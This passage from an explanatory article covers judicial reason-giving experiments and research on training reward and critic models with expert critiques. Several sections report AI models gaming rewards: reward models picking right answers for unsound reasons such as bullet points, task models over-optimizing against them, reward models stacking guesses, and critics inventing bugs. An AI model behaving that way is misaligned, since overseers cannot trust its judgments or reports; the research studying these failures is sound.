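The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave a different kind of answer in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons". He pointed out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a judge lets a tenant stop paying rent because the heating has failed, and explains that landlords must keep homes fit to live in. That reason also covers a home without running water. The judge is now committed to ruling the same way there, or to explaining why not, even if the real cause of the first ruling was dislike of the landlord. Schauer thought courts sometimes give no reasons partly because they don't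 want to commit themselves on cases they haven't seen.

An expert's critique can commit her to later judgments in the same way. If the doctor marks down Note A because nobody is responsible for restarting the furosemide, she should also mark down a note that pauses a blood thinner without a plan. Developers can check whether she does without knowing what she was thinking when she read Note A. If she doesn't, they can ask her what exception she is making, and her answer may be more informative than the original reason.

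### What judges leave out

Researchers have studied what influences judges by giving them the same case with small changes. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on a lightly edited appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent (an earlier ruling on a similar question) and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, though the defendant's character was legally irrelevant.

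Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other defendant's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

With only about 16 judges per defendant, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. It may also depend on the type of case. In a preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

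Written reasons can also leave out a legal influence. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Yet in an experiment by Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), precedent seemed to have a significant influence on them. They usually read the earlier cases first and spent more time on them than on the statutes, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons. The American judges, by contrast, discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions. In both countries, the written reasons followed the local rules about what a judge may cite.

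The effect of precedent in China calls for some caution, because a larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), found little sign of such an effect among 299 judges from seven countries, including China. It seems clearer that judges can justify a biased decision in legal terms. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that Chinese judges could use a range of legal techniques to do so.

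### Writing the reasons before the ruling

In the war crimes experiment, judges wrote their reasons after they had decided. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) tested whether writing reasons before deciding would make judges less biased. An earlier version in Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), gives the details.

The 145 Chinese judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. They had to decide whether this was self-defense or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Some also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. Another court would deal with the bribe separately, so it should have made no difference to their decisions.

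| How judges decided | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| After writing reasons | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| After a one-minute pause | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Having judges write their reasons first cut the effect of the bribe by about three quarters, but so did making them wait for one minute. The benefit may therefore come from slowing down rather than from writing reasons. Each group had only about 24 judges, and the reduction was only marginally significant for writing and just short of marginal significance for the pause.

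Another case tested whether writing also weakens influences that should count. Judges sentenced a thief who, in one version, had recently served time for another theft. The earlier conviction added about a year to the sentence whether judges decided directly, wrote first or waited. Writing and waiting seem to have reduced the irrelevant influence without removing the relevant one.

Writing reasons first can also change the decision. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, judges decided a case in which a poor man injured a passerby while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. Liu read the law as requiring him to pay full compensation. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 65% ordered it, compared with 32% of those who decided first. When a task has a standard that experts are supposed to apply, this result is a reason for developers to have them write before they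 decide.

The effect of writing reasons also depends on who writes them. In the published article, Liu reports that delegating the reasons to someone else, as judges often do with law clerks, reinforced bias. A clerk who starts from the judge's conclusion has to defend it, and may never tell the judge that they can't find sound reasons for it. AI models that draft opinions could have the same effect. An archive seldom shows who drafted an opinion or when the judge reached a decision, so developers can't easily identify the opinions in which writing acted as a check on the judge's thinking.

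### Parole decisions and meal breaks

A popular summary of legal realism, often attributed to Frank, is that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso seemed to confirm something like it in 2011. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges, who took two meal breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to that level after the break.

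The order of the cases was not random, however. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

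Glöckner offered another explanation in 2016. Favorable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would produce a similar decline even if hunger did not make them harsher. His simulations suggested that this could account for much of the effect. The original study is therefore weak evidence about hunger. The experiments are a better guide to what opinions omit, because the researchers controlled which version each judge saw.

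### AI models given the same cases

An AI model trained on many judicial opinions might learn the judges' unstated sympathies or only their stated reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Prompting it to decide more like a human judge didn't work.

Law students gave similar results. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions followed the law rather than sympathy, while the judges' decisions did the opposite. Students may resemble language models because both learn law largely from written texts and have never had to sentence anyone.

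The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner returned to the subject. In another experiment, on which state's or country's law should apply to a dispute, AI models followed the rules every time, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors. Posner argues that AI models learn the "official story" told in opinions and have no access to the motives behind it.

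This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't establish it. Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions and avoid prejudice, which could make a model ignore sympathy regardless of what it learned from judicial opinions. GPT-4o's training data may also have included text about the war crimes experiment, which was published nine years earlier. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five AI models on cases adapted from the psychological literature, instead of reusing the originals, to reduce the risk that the models had already been trained on them.

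When a model and human judges decide differently, neither is necessarily at fault. Some legal standards deliberately leave room for discretion, so a judge who departs from the most literal reading may be using that discretion well. A model that ignores a defendant's character follows the law, but it is a poor predictor of what the 32 judges would have done.

### Predicting rulings from opinions

In principle, a model could learn what influences courts' rulings without relying on the stated reasons. It could compare the facts of thousands of cases with the rulings, much as policy capturing compares cues with an expert's ratings. But the facts usually come from the opinion, and the judge already knew the ruling when writing it, which may have affected which facts were included and how they were described.

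*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that only 12 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions actually predicted them. In many of the others, the model read text from the final judgment, which can include the verdict. Many researchers have overlooked this problem or had no alternative.

A case summary can reveal the outcome even when the verdict has been left out. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals, such as claims of unfair dismissal. Their models read short summaries of the facts, written by an AI that was told to leave out the outcome. Legal experts still found language that gave away the result in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims.

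The researchers then had an AI model review 5,000 three-word phrases, and it picked out 200 that might reveal a ruling, such as "respondents failed to". A simple program trained on only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who specialized in employment law and had the same summaries. The program had learned how judges write about losing parties, which doesn't help someone decide whether to bring a claim.

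When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases before training, accuracy hardly fell. They conclude that opinions contain useful information even without the giveaways. That may be right, but the filter was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, the AI model and a law professor agreed about which ones were revealing only 53% of the time, so other giveaways probably remained. Deleting phrases also can't restore facts that a judge left out because they didn't fit the ruling, and hindsight bias could make such omissions more likely.

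Documents from before the ruling avoid the problem. Watson and colleagues cite earlier research on the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when they had to use such documents. Part of the drop may occur because early documents can lack evidence that the court saw later.

Lera and colleagues built their forecasts from 835,190 filings and orders in 102,721 American civil cases, using only what was on record at the time. They included settlements, which ended 34% of the cases. Their forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with about 44% for always predicting that the plaintiff would lose. When the forecast probability of a win or a loss was above 90%, the forecast was right 95% to 97% of the time, so some cases are very predictable. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts for those cases but helped little with the unpredictable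 ones.

### Choosing what to teach from opinions

Judicial opinions are good training data for a model that has to write legal arguments. They show which reasons courts accept, and how judges apply a rule to new facts or explain why an earlier case doesn't apply. They are useful for this even if the stated reasons didn't cause the ruling. Developers do need to check what happened to each opinion afterwards, because a higher court may have rejected its reasoning, and the data shouldn't present reasoning that is no longer binding as current law.

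Appeals court opinions are especially close to expert critiques, since in them judges examine another judge's work and explain what was wrong with it. Sometimes an appeals court upholds a ruling but replaces the reasons. Hutcheson knew of sound judges whose decisions were "hardly ever" upheld for the reasons they gave. Such cases could teach a model to distinguish a correct ruling from a bad argument for it. Dissents, in which a judge on the same court explains why the majority is wrong, add opposing arguments about the same case.

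A model that forecasts rulings needs other data. Developers can train it on filings made before the outcome, include cases that settled, and test it on later cases. They can take a case's outcome from the opinion but should keep the opinion's account of the facts out of the model's input.

Finding out why courts rule as they do takes experiments in which only one feature changes. Even good forecasts can't show this, because sympathetic defendants may also have better lawyers or stronger cases. Developers can run the same experiments on their models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how far skilled advocacy sways AI judges, gives identical prompts to 20 model set-ups so that their decisions can be compared directly. Developers could use Liu's robbery case to check whether a model's sentence changes when the stolen money was a bribe.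 If they then ask the model to predict a human judge's sentence, the prediction should be longer with the bribe, because the bribe added more than a year when judges decided directly.

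## Training reward models on reasons

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, instead of only producing a score. It can reach the right verdict and give reasons that had little to do with it. Developers usually train these models on comparisons by reinforcement learning. The model gets a reward of 1 when it picks the answer that people preferred and 0 when it doesn't, whatever reasons it wrote.

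Rewarding only the final answer works well in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number. It works less well when a reward model chooses between two answers, because a guess is right half the time. When Note B is the correct choice, a model that picks it only because it is shorter still gets the full reward.

If the doctor also wrote down her reason, developers could check the model's reasoning against it. Several 2026 studies tested whether such checks improve reward models and the task models trained with them.

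### Right verdict, wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathizes and suggests a few steps, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer has bullet points. A task model trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

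Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks to see whether this matters in practice. Each benchmark is a set of answer pairs with a known preference.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct verdicts, RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Correct verdicts, PPE Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
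| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B was right for a sound reason only 30.6% of the time, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same task model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The task model kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general ability when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its average score collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. This over-optimization could not be predicted from the accuracy of the reward models' verdicts.

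Two other groups found the same problem when they compared models' reasons with human ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons covered only slightly more than half as many of the human annotators' points. In the example about advertisements for "Tips", both models chose correctly, but o3's reasons covered three of the four human points and o3-mini's covered none. o3-mini praised the winning answer's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", but did not count the characters.

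Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques. Lai and colleagues found a rate of 12% for the same model. The rate evidently depends on how strictly researchers compare the reasons.

#### What counts as unsound

*R-Align* calls a reason "unsound" if it misses the decisive points in a reference reason, so a reward model that finds a different real fault also fails. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the references must be fairly objective because the strongest models rarely fail. Gemini 3 Pro's role weakens this argument, because it both wrote the references and judged the matches, and it also had the lowest failure rate of any model tested. On HelpSteer3, it failed 5.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the thinking version of GPT-5.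 People checked 53 of Gemini's decisions about matches and mostly agreed with them, but they treated the references as correct.

The researchers also measured how well each benchmark result predicted the task model's final performance. On HelpSteer3, the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned had a correlation of 0.95 with performance, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. Most of that gap comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Across the other six, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81, so the combined measure is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin. RRM-32B is also larger than the others and was trained differently, and either difference could have contributed to the collapse.

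### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

*R-Align* is also the name of a training method that uses a stricter reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and the reason matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reward model that picks Note B for being short now gets nothing, the same as one that picks Note A.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons by merging several annotators' comments into one explanation. The other datasets had no comments, so the researchers told Gemini which answer was better and had it explain why. During training, a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, decided whether the reasons matched.

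Lai and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes with this rule and, for comparison, with verdicts alone. They then used each reward model to train a task model that had initially averaged 53.9 points across eight tests.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Unsound reasons among them | Task model's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
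| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the 14B model slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. Adding reasons hardly changed its accuracy on HelpSteer3 but produced a task model that was about two points better at both sizes.

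With the 8B reward model, adding reasons raised the task model's score on WildBench, a test of everyday requests, from 84.3 to 89.2, but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 30.3 to 26.9. The task model had scored 32.0 on IFBench before training. Every run penalized answers much longer than a reference answer, so the improvements probably don't come from longer answers.

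### Giving credit for each reason

Wang, Liu and colleagues give critiques partial credit. With a single yes-or-no match, a critique that covers three of the doctor's four points but misses the decisive one would get the same score as a critique that covers none.

1. GPT-5 splits HelpSteer3's written reasons for each choice into separate points.
2. The reward model lists its own reasons, with the most important first, and then gives its verdict.
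3. Another AI model matches the two lists one to one. Each of the reward model's reasons can match only one human point, so a broad remark such as "B is more complete" can't earn credit for several.
4. A formula called average precision turns the matches into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The program multiplies the score by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong.

Average precision is

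$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P(k)\, m_k$$

where $n$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the reward model's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match.

Suppose the doctor's comments on the discharge notes make four points: Note A has no plan for restarting the furosemide, the omission matters because the patient has heart failure, Note B gives the family doctor a date, and Note B leaves out the warning signs. The reward model picks Note B and gives four reasons.

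| Rank | Reward model's reason | Match | Share of matches so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note A doesn't say who restarts the furosemide | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | Note B tells the family doctor when to act | Yes | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | Note B is shorter | No | – |
| 4 | Note B should list warning signs | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69, and since the verdict is correct, the reward is also 0.69. If two remarks about style had come first, with the three matches at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the score would have been 0.36. This scoring encourages the reward model to start with what mattered most to the doctor.

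The formula doesn't penalize wrong reasons at the end of the list, so a reward model could add ten guesses after its real reasons and raise its score slightly whenever one happened to match. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited the number of reasons when they tested models, but not during training.

The last step, multiplying by the verdict, was necessary. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the reward model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

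#### What the method improved

The researchers trained two models with this reward and compared them with the same models trained on verdicts alone. They tested both versions of each model on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model detects subtle differences in content despite differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which focuses on hard questions of knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
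|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

They also trained task models with the two larger reward models. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, adding reasons raised the score from 62.0% to 69.1%. On the other part, the score rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance.

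Before training, the reward model's reasons covered 25% of the points humans made in HelpSteer3. This share fell to 21% after training on verdicts alone and rose to 37% when the reward included reasons. Covering every point isn't a realistic goal, since even two peer reviewers of the same paper usually raise different criticisms.

On a creative writing test with different annotators, the share fell from 23.9% to 16.8% after training on verdicts alone, but rose slightly to 25.3% after training with reasons. Training on reasons therefore prevented a decline on this test but taught the model little new. Much of the improvement on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

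Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. When the reward included reasons, the share fell below 0.1%.

### When most comparisons have no reasons

Written reasons are expensive, so a developer may have them for 12,000 comparisons and only choices for another 48,000. Wang, Wang and colleagues, a different team at Alibaba, gave a reward model a bonus when its main arguments overlapped enough with those in the human reasons. When they used the bonus only for comparisons with human reasons and rewarded only verdicts on the rest, the model did worse than if they had ignored the reasons. They suspect that the two kinds of reward conflicted.

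They trained a helper model on the comparisons with human reasons to predict the bonus for the rest. The helper has to keep learning as the reward model's writing changes, because a frozen helper became less accurate over time. With this method, a 7B reward model averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 64.8%, which leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.

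In a further test, four AI judges compared two task models, one trained with this reward model and the other with the verdict-only version. On average, the judges preferred the first model 52% of the time and the second 39%; the rest were ties. The first model also wrote shorter answers.

#### Two results that did not hold up

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, ran both of these methods on other base models. Averaged across seven benchmarks, the two methods gave almost no benefit, and the paper's own method did better.

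| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Method of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 12,000, all with human reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Method of Wang, Wang and colleagues | 60,000, of which 12,000 with human reasons | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000, of which 12,000 with human reasons | 69.2% | 70.3% |

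The method that scores each reason needs human reasons for every comparison, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons. It still performed almost as well as verdict-only training on all 60,000. Each reason may have helped as much as several verdicts without reasons, or the other 48,000 comparisons may have added little. Li and colleagues don't report a test of verdict-only training on the same 12,000, which would have settled this.

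The method with the helper model used the same 60,000 comparisons as verdict-only training, and it scored 0.3 points higher on one base model and 0.2 points lower on the other. This is a null result, though the team may have tuned its own method more carefully than the rival methods.

#### Turning reasons into checklists

*EnGRICH* also uses a helper, but this one writes a checklist of one to five points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. For the discharge notes, one point might be "Note A doesn't say who restarts the furosemide". A separate checker then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. The score is

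$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of matched points, $u$ the number missing and $e$ the number the critique gets wrong. A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Getting a point wrong costs more than leaving it out, which discourages bluffing. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only if its verdict is correct.

*EnGRICH* also uses the checklist when every attempt at a comparison ends in the wrong verdict. These attempts all get the same reward, so the reward model learns nothing from them. *EnGRICH* then shows the model one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist and has it try again, without revealing which answer people preferred.

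The helper first learns to write checklists from the 12,000 human reasons. It then learns from all 60,000 comparisons, and is rewarded when its checklists give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. This second stage seems essential. When Li and colleagues froze the helper after the first stage, the Gemma model's average fell to about 66.7%, below verdict-only training. When they used checklists only for the 12,000 comparisons with human reasons, the average was about 67.4%, the same as verdict-only training. In this experiment, human reasons helped only when they were a starting point for checklists on other data.

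The task model also improved. It scored 21.4 on Arena Hard when trained with the *EnGRICH* reward model, compared with 19.2 for verdict-only training and 18.9 and 19.7 for the two older methods.

### Critiques compared with rubrics and scores

All the experiments so far compare reasons with bare choices. Developers could also turn an expert's critiques into a rubric, or ask the expert only for a score. Ye and Benton (2026) tested these options in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using versions of Claude Opus as the expert.

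The researchers used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed AI safety research project. The reward model started as a copy of the task model, so it was much weaker than the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique and a score for each answer in a sample, and the researchers used these to improve the reward model. As the task model changed, they collected critiques of its newer answers and updated the reward model again.

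To find out how much improvement was possible, they also had the expert score every answer during training, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. This raised the quality of the stories by 39 points and the research plans by 18. They then measured each method by the share of this gain that it achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with full expert grading} - \text{starting score}}$$

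For the stories, a share of 35% means an improvement of about 14 points.

| What the reward model learned from | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions, with no critiques | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on critiques | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Example critiques in the prompt, chosen for each task | About 35% | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full critiques | 80–100% | 100% |

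Fine-tuning means further training that changes the model itself, whereas a rubric or an example in the prompt only changes its instructions.

For the stories, the researchers trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, using as many expert samples as the critique method that used the most. It did badly. After every update, the task model began to over-optimize within 200 training steps.

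#### What the comparison shows about format

Fine-tuning on full critiques worked far better than prompting with rubrics, but the advantage may come from fine-tuning on more data rather than from the format. The researchers fine-tuned on thousands of critiques, while they based each rubric on about ten answers and put it in the prompt. When they put full critiques in the prompt, the results were no better than with rubrics. On the research plans, rubrics did no better than the original grading instructions, perhaps because Haiku was already a fairly good judge.

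The comparison between critiques and scores is better controlled, because both reward models were fine-tuned on the same amount of data. In another version, the researchers kept only the written feedback, and the reward model still achieved about 80% of the possible gain, so the feedback evidently contained most of the information in the scores.

One remaining difference is that the reward model trained on critiques writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer, while the scores-only model produces a number immediately. Some of the benefit could come from reasoning first, regardless of whose reasons the model learned. A fairer test would let a reward model reason in its own words and train it only on the expert's scores.

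Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied between runs. Claude Opus also graded the final answers. A 100% gain therefore means that Claude rated the answers as highly as it did under full grading, but human readers might have disagreed.

The savings may also help human experts less than they appear to. The fine-tuning method for stories that needed the least data still started with 3,000 critiques and required 1,500 more at every update. If a senior doctor took ten minutes per critique, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

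### Learning from the expert or from a stronger model

When a strong AI model writes the reasons, the reward model may improve because it is learning from the strong model's knowledge. Researchers call this distillation. It can be useful, but its success gives little evidence about whether human experts should write reasons.

This is a serious problem for *R-Align*. The reward models trained on reasons had references from Gemini 3 Pro, while those trained on verdicts alone had no help from Gemini. The first group could therefore have learned from Gemini's explanations of coding mistakes that the annotators had missed. For HelpSteer3, the references at least began as human comments, but Lai and colleagues don't report separate results for training on that part of the data.

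The study by Ye and Benton uses distillation by design, with Claude standing in for a human. This substitution may still make critiques look more useful than they would be if a human wrote them. Claude wrote its feedback before choosing a score, so the feedback could influence the score directly, whereas a doctor may decide first and explain afterwards.

*EnGRICH* also used a strong AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn human reasons into reference checklists. Performance rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human reasons from zero to 12,000. But each added reason came with another checklist from Qwen3.7-Max, so it's unclear whether the reasons or the checklists helped.

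The work by Wang, Liu and colleagues is better evidence for human reasons because the points came from people and GPT-5 only split them up. A model the same size as the larger reward model did the matching during training. Matching also seems to need little expertise. When the researchers measured models' reasons with two AI matchers, one much stronger at reasoning than the other, the results were nearly identical.

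#### Reasons without a stronger teacher

An older experiment removes the stronger teacher altogether. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told Mistral-7B which of two answers was preferred and had it write a reason. They then trained the same model on the choices and its own reasons. They used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model, and added a term for the reasons:

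$$L = L_{\text{choice}} - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

Here $L$ is the loss that training reduces, $L_{\text{choice}}$ is the usual term for choices, and $\gamma$ sets how much the reasons count. The last term is the log probability the model gives to reason $r$, given request $x$ and the fact that answer $y_w$ beat answer $y_l$.

On one dataset, the model trained on choices alone needed about 9,000 comparisons before it beat the starting model 60% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained on both choices and reasons needed about 3,000. The content of the reasons mattered. When the researchers shuffled them so that each explained the wrong comparison, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of contests against the model trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the reasons' meaning, the resulting model won 10%.

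These results rule out a stronger teacher as the source of the benefit, but some of it may come from training on "be concise" thousands of times, which doesn't take an expert to write. The model learned faster from general reasons, such as that an answer was clear and concise, than from detailed ones. On the same dataset, the model trained on choices alone wrote answers more than five times as long as those from the model trained with reasons. The shuffling test doesn't measure the value of good reasons, because bad reasons can ruin a model even if good ones don't help it much.

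#### What people's reasons can add

A small test by Wang, Wang and colleagues suggests that human reasons contain information AI models lack. They labeled 49 critiques written by reward models as correct or incorrect, then had AI models check the critiques in two ways.

| Model checking the critiques | Judged directly | Compared with the main points of human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% correct | 73% correct |
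| GPT-5 mini | 49% correct | 86% correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% correct | 92% correct |

The human reasons helped every model, but helped the strongest one least. Newer models may gain even less on everyday questions, though perhaps not on questions where the doctor has knowledge they lack.

Developers can separate the value of an expert's reasons from distillation by training reward models on the same comparisons under four conditions:

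- the expert's choices alone
- her choices with her own reasons
- her choices with reasons that an AI model wrote after seeing them
- her choices with AI-written reasons that she has corrected

In all four, the reward model should reason before giving its verdict, and the last three should use the same AI model for the matching. If the expert's own reasons work no better than the AI-written ones, her time is better spent making more choices. If the corrected reasons work as well as her own, she can edit reasons instead of writing them.

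None of the experiments above used senior specialists; their human reasons all came from HelpSteer3. Specialists might help more, because they notice faults that both AI models and ordinary annotators miss. Their reasons are also harder to match automatically. An AI model might fail to match "no bloods booked" with "nobody is checking whether he can go back on his water tablet", though both describe the same gap in Note A, and it would then penalize a reward model for giving a correct reason in different words. Before training, developers can have the doctor check a hundred of the AI model's matching decisions, including some pairs it rejected.

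## Training critics and task models on critiques

Developers can train a reward model on expert critiques to improve its scores. They can also use critiques to train a critic, which is a model that writes critiques, or to train the task model directly so that its first draft has fewer faults.

### Teaching a model to find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI built an early critic model by paying people to write critiques of short summaries and training the model to imitate those critiques. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

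Other people then looked for flaws in new summaries, with or without eight of the model's critiques to help them. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, people found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help didn't seem to make people accept many more false criticisms.

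The critic model had to name a flaw even when the summary was perfect, so Saunders and colleagues also trained it to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was helpful. The model was better at detecting poor summaries than at identifying what was wrong with them, and this gap was not clearly smaller in larger models.

#### Planting bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. To make training data, they had contractors plant bugs in code, because much ordinary code had no serious bug and contractors often disagreed about which critique of it was better.

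1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. Knowing where the bug is, the contractor ranks several critiques of the code.
4. The developers train a reward model on the rankings and use it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

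Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues called the rate "still quite high". Critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

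Because CriticGPT learned from planted bugs, it also tended to skip kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. If a hospital trained a critic by deleting the warning signs from good discharge notes, the critic might never learn to check whether someone will restart a paused medicine.

#### Critics in 2026

General-purpose models can now write good critiques without special training, as GPT-5.2's peer reviews showed. But models still invent claims, and recent ones did so about chess moves even with help from a chess engine.

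Researchers now often reward critics when their critiques improve the answer. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm, has another model revise the answer using each critique. To discourage generic comments, it treats a critique that produces no improvement as neutral.

Rewarding improvement can still credit a critique that didn't cause it. For example, the doctor's assistant model might criticize a note's font while the task model happens to fix the furosemide entry. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore tests a reward based on the draft, the critique and the revision together. The reward depends on whether the critique named a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it.

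Planting errors has also become cheaper. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) used a program to insert four kinds of mistakes in quoting table values, producing training examples for a small critic without contractors.

### One model criticizes and another revises

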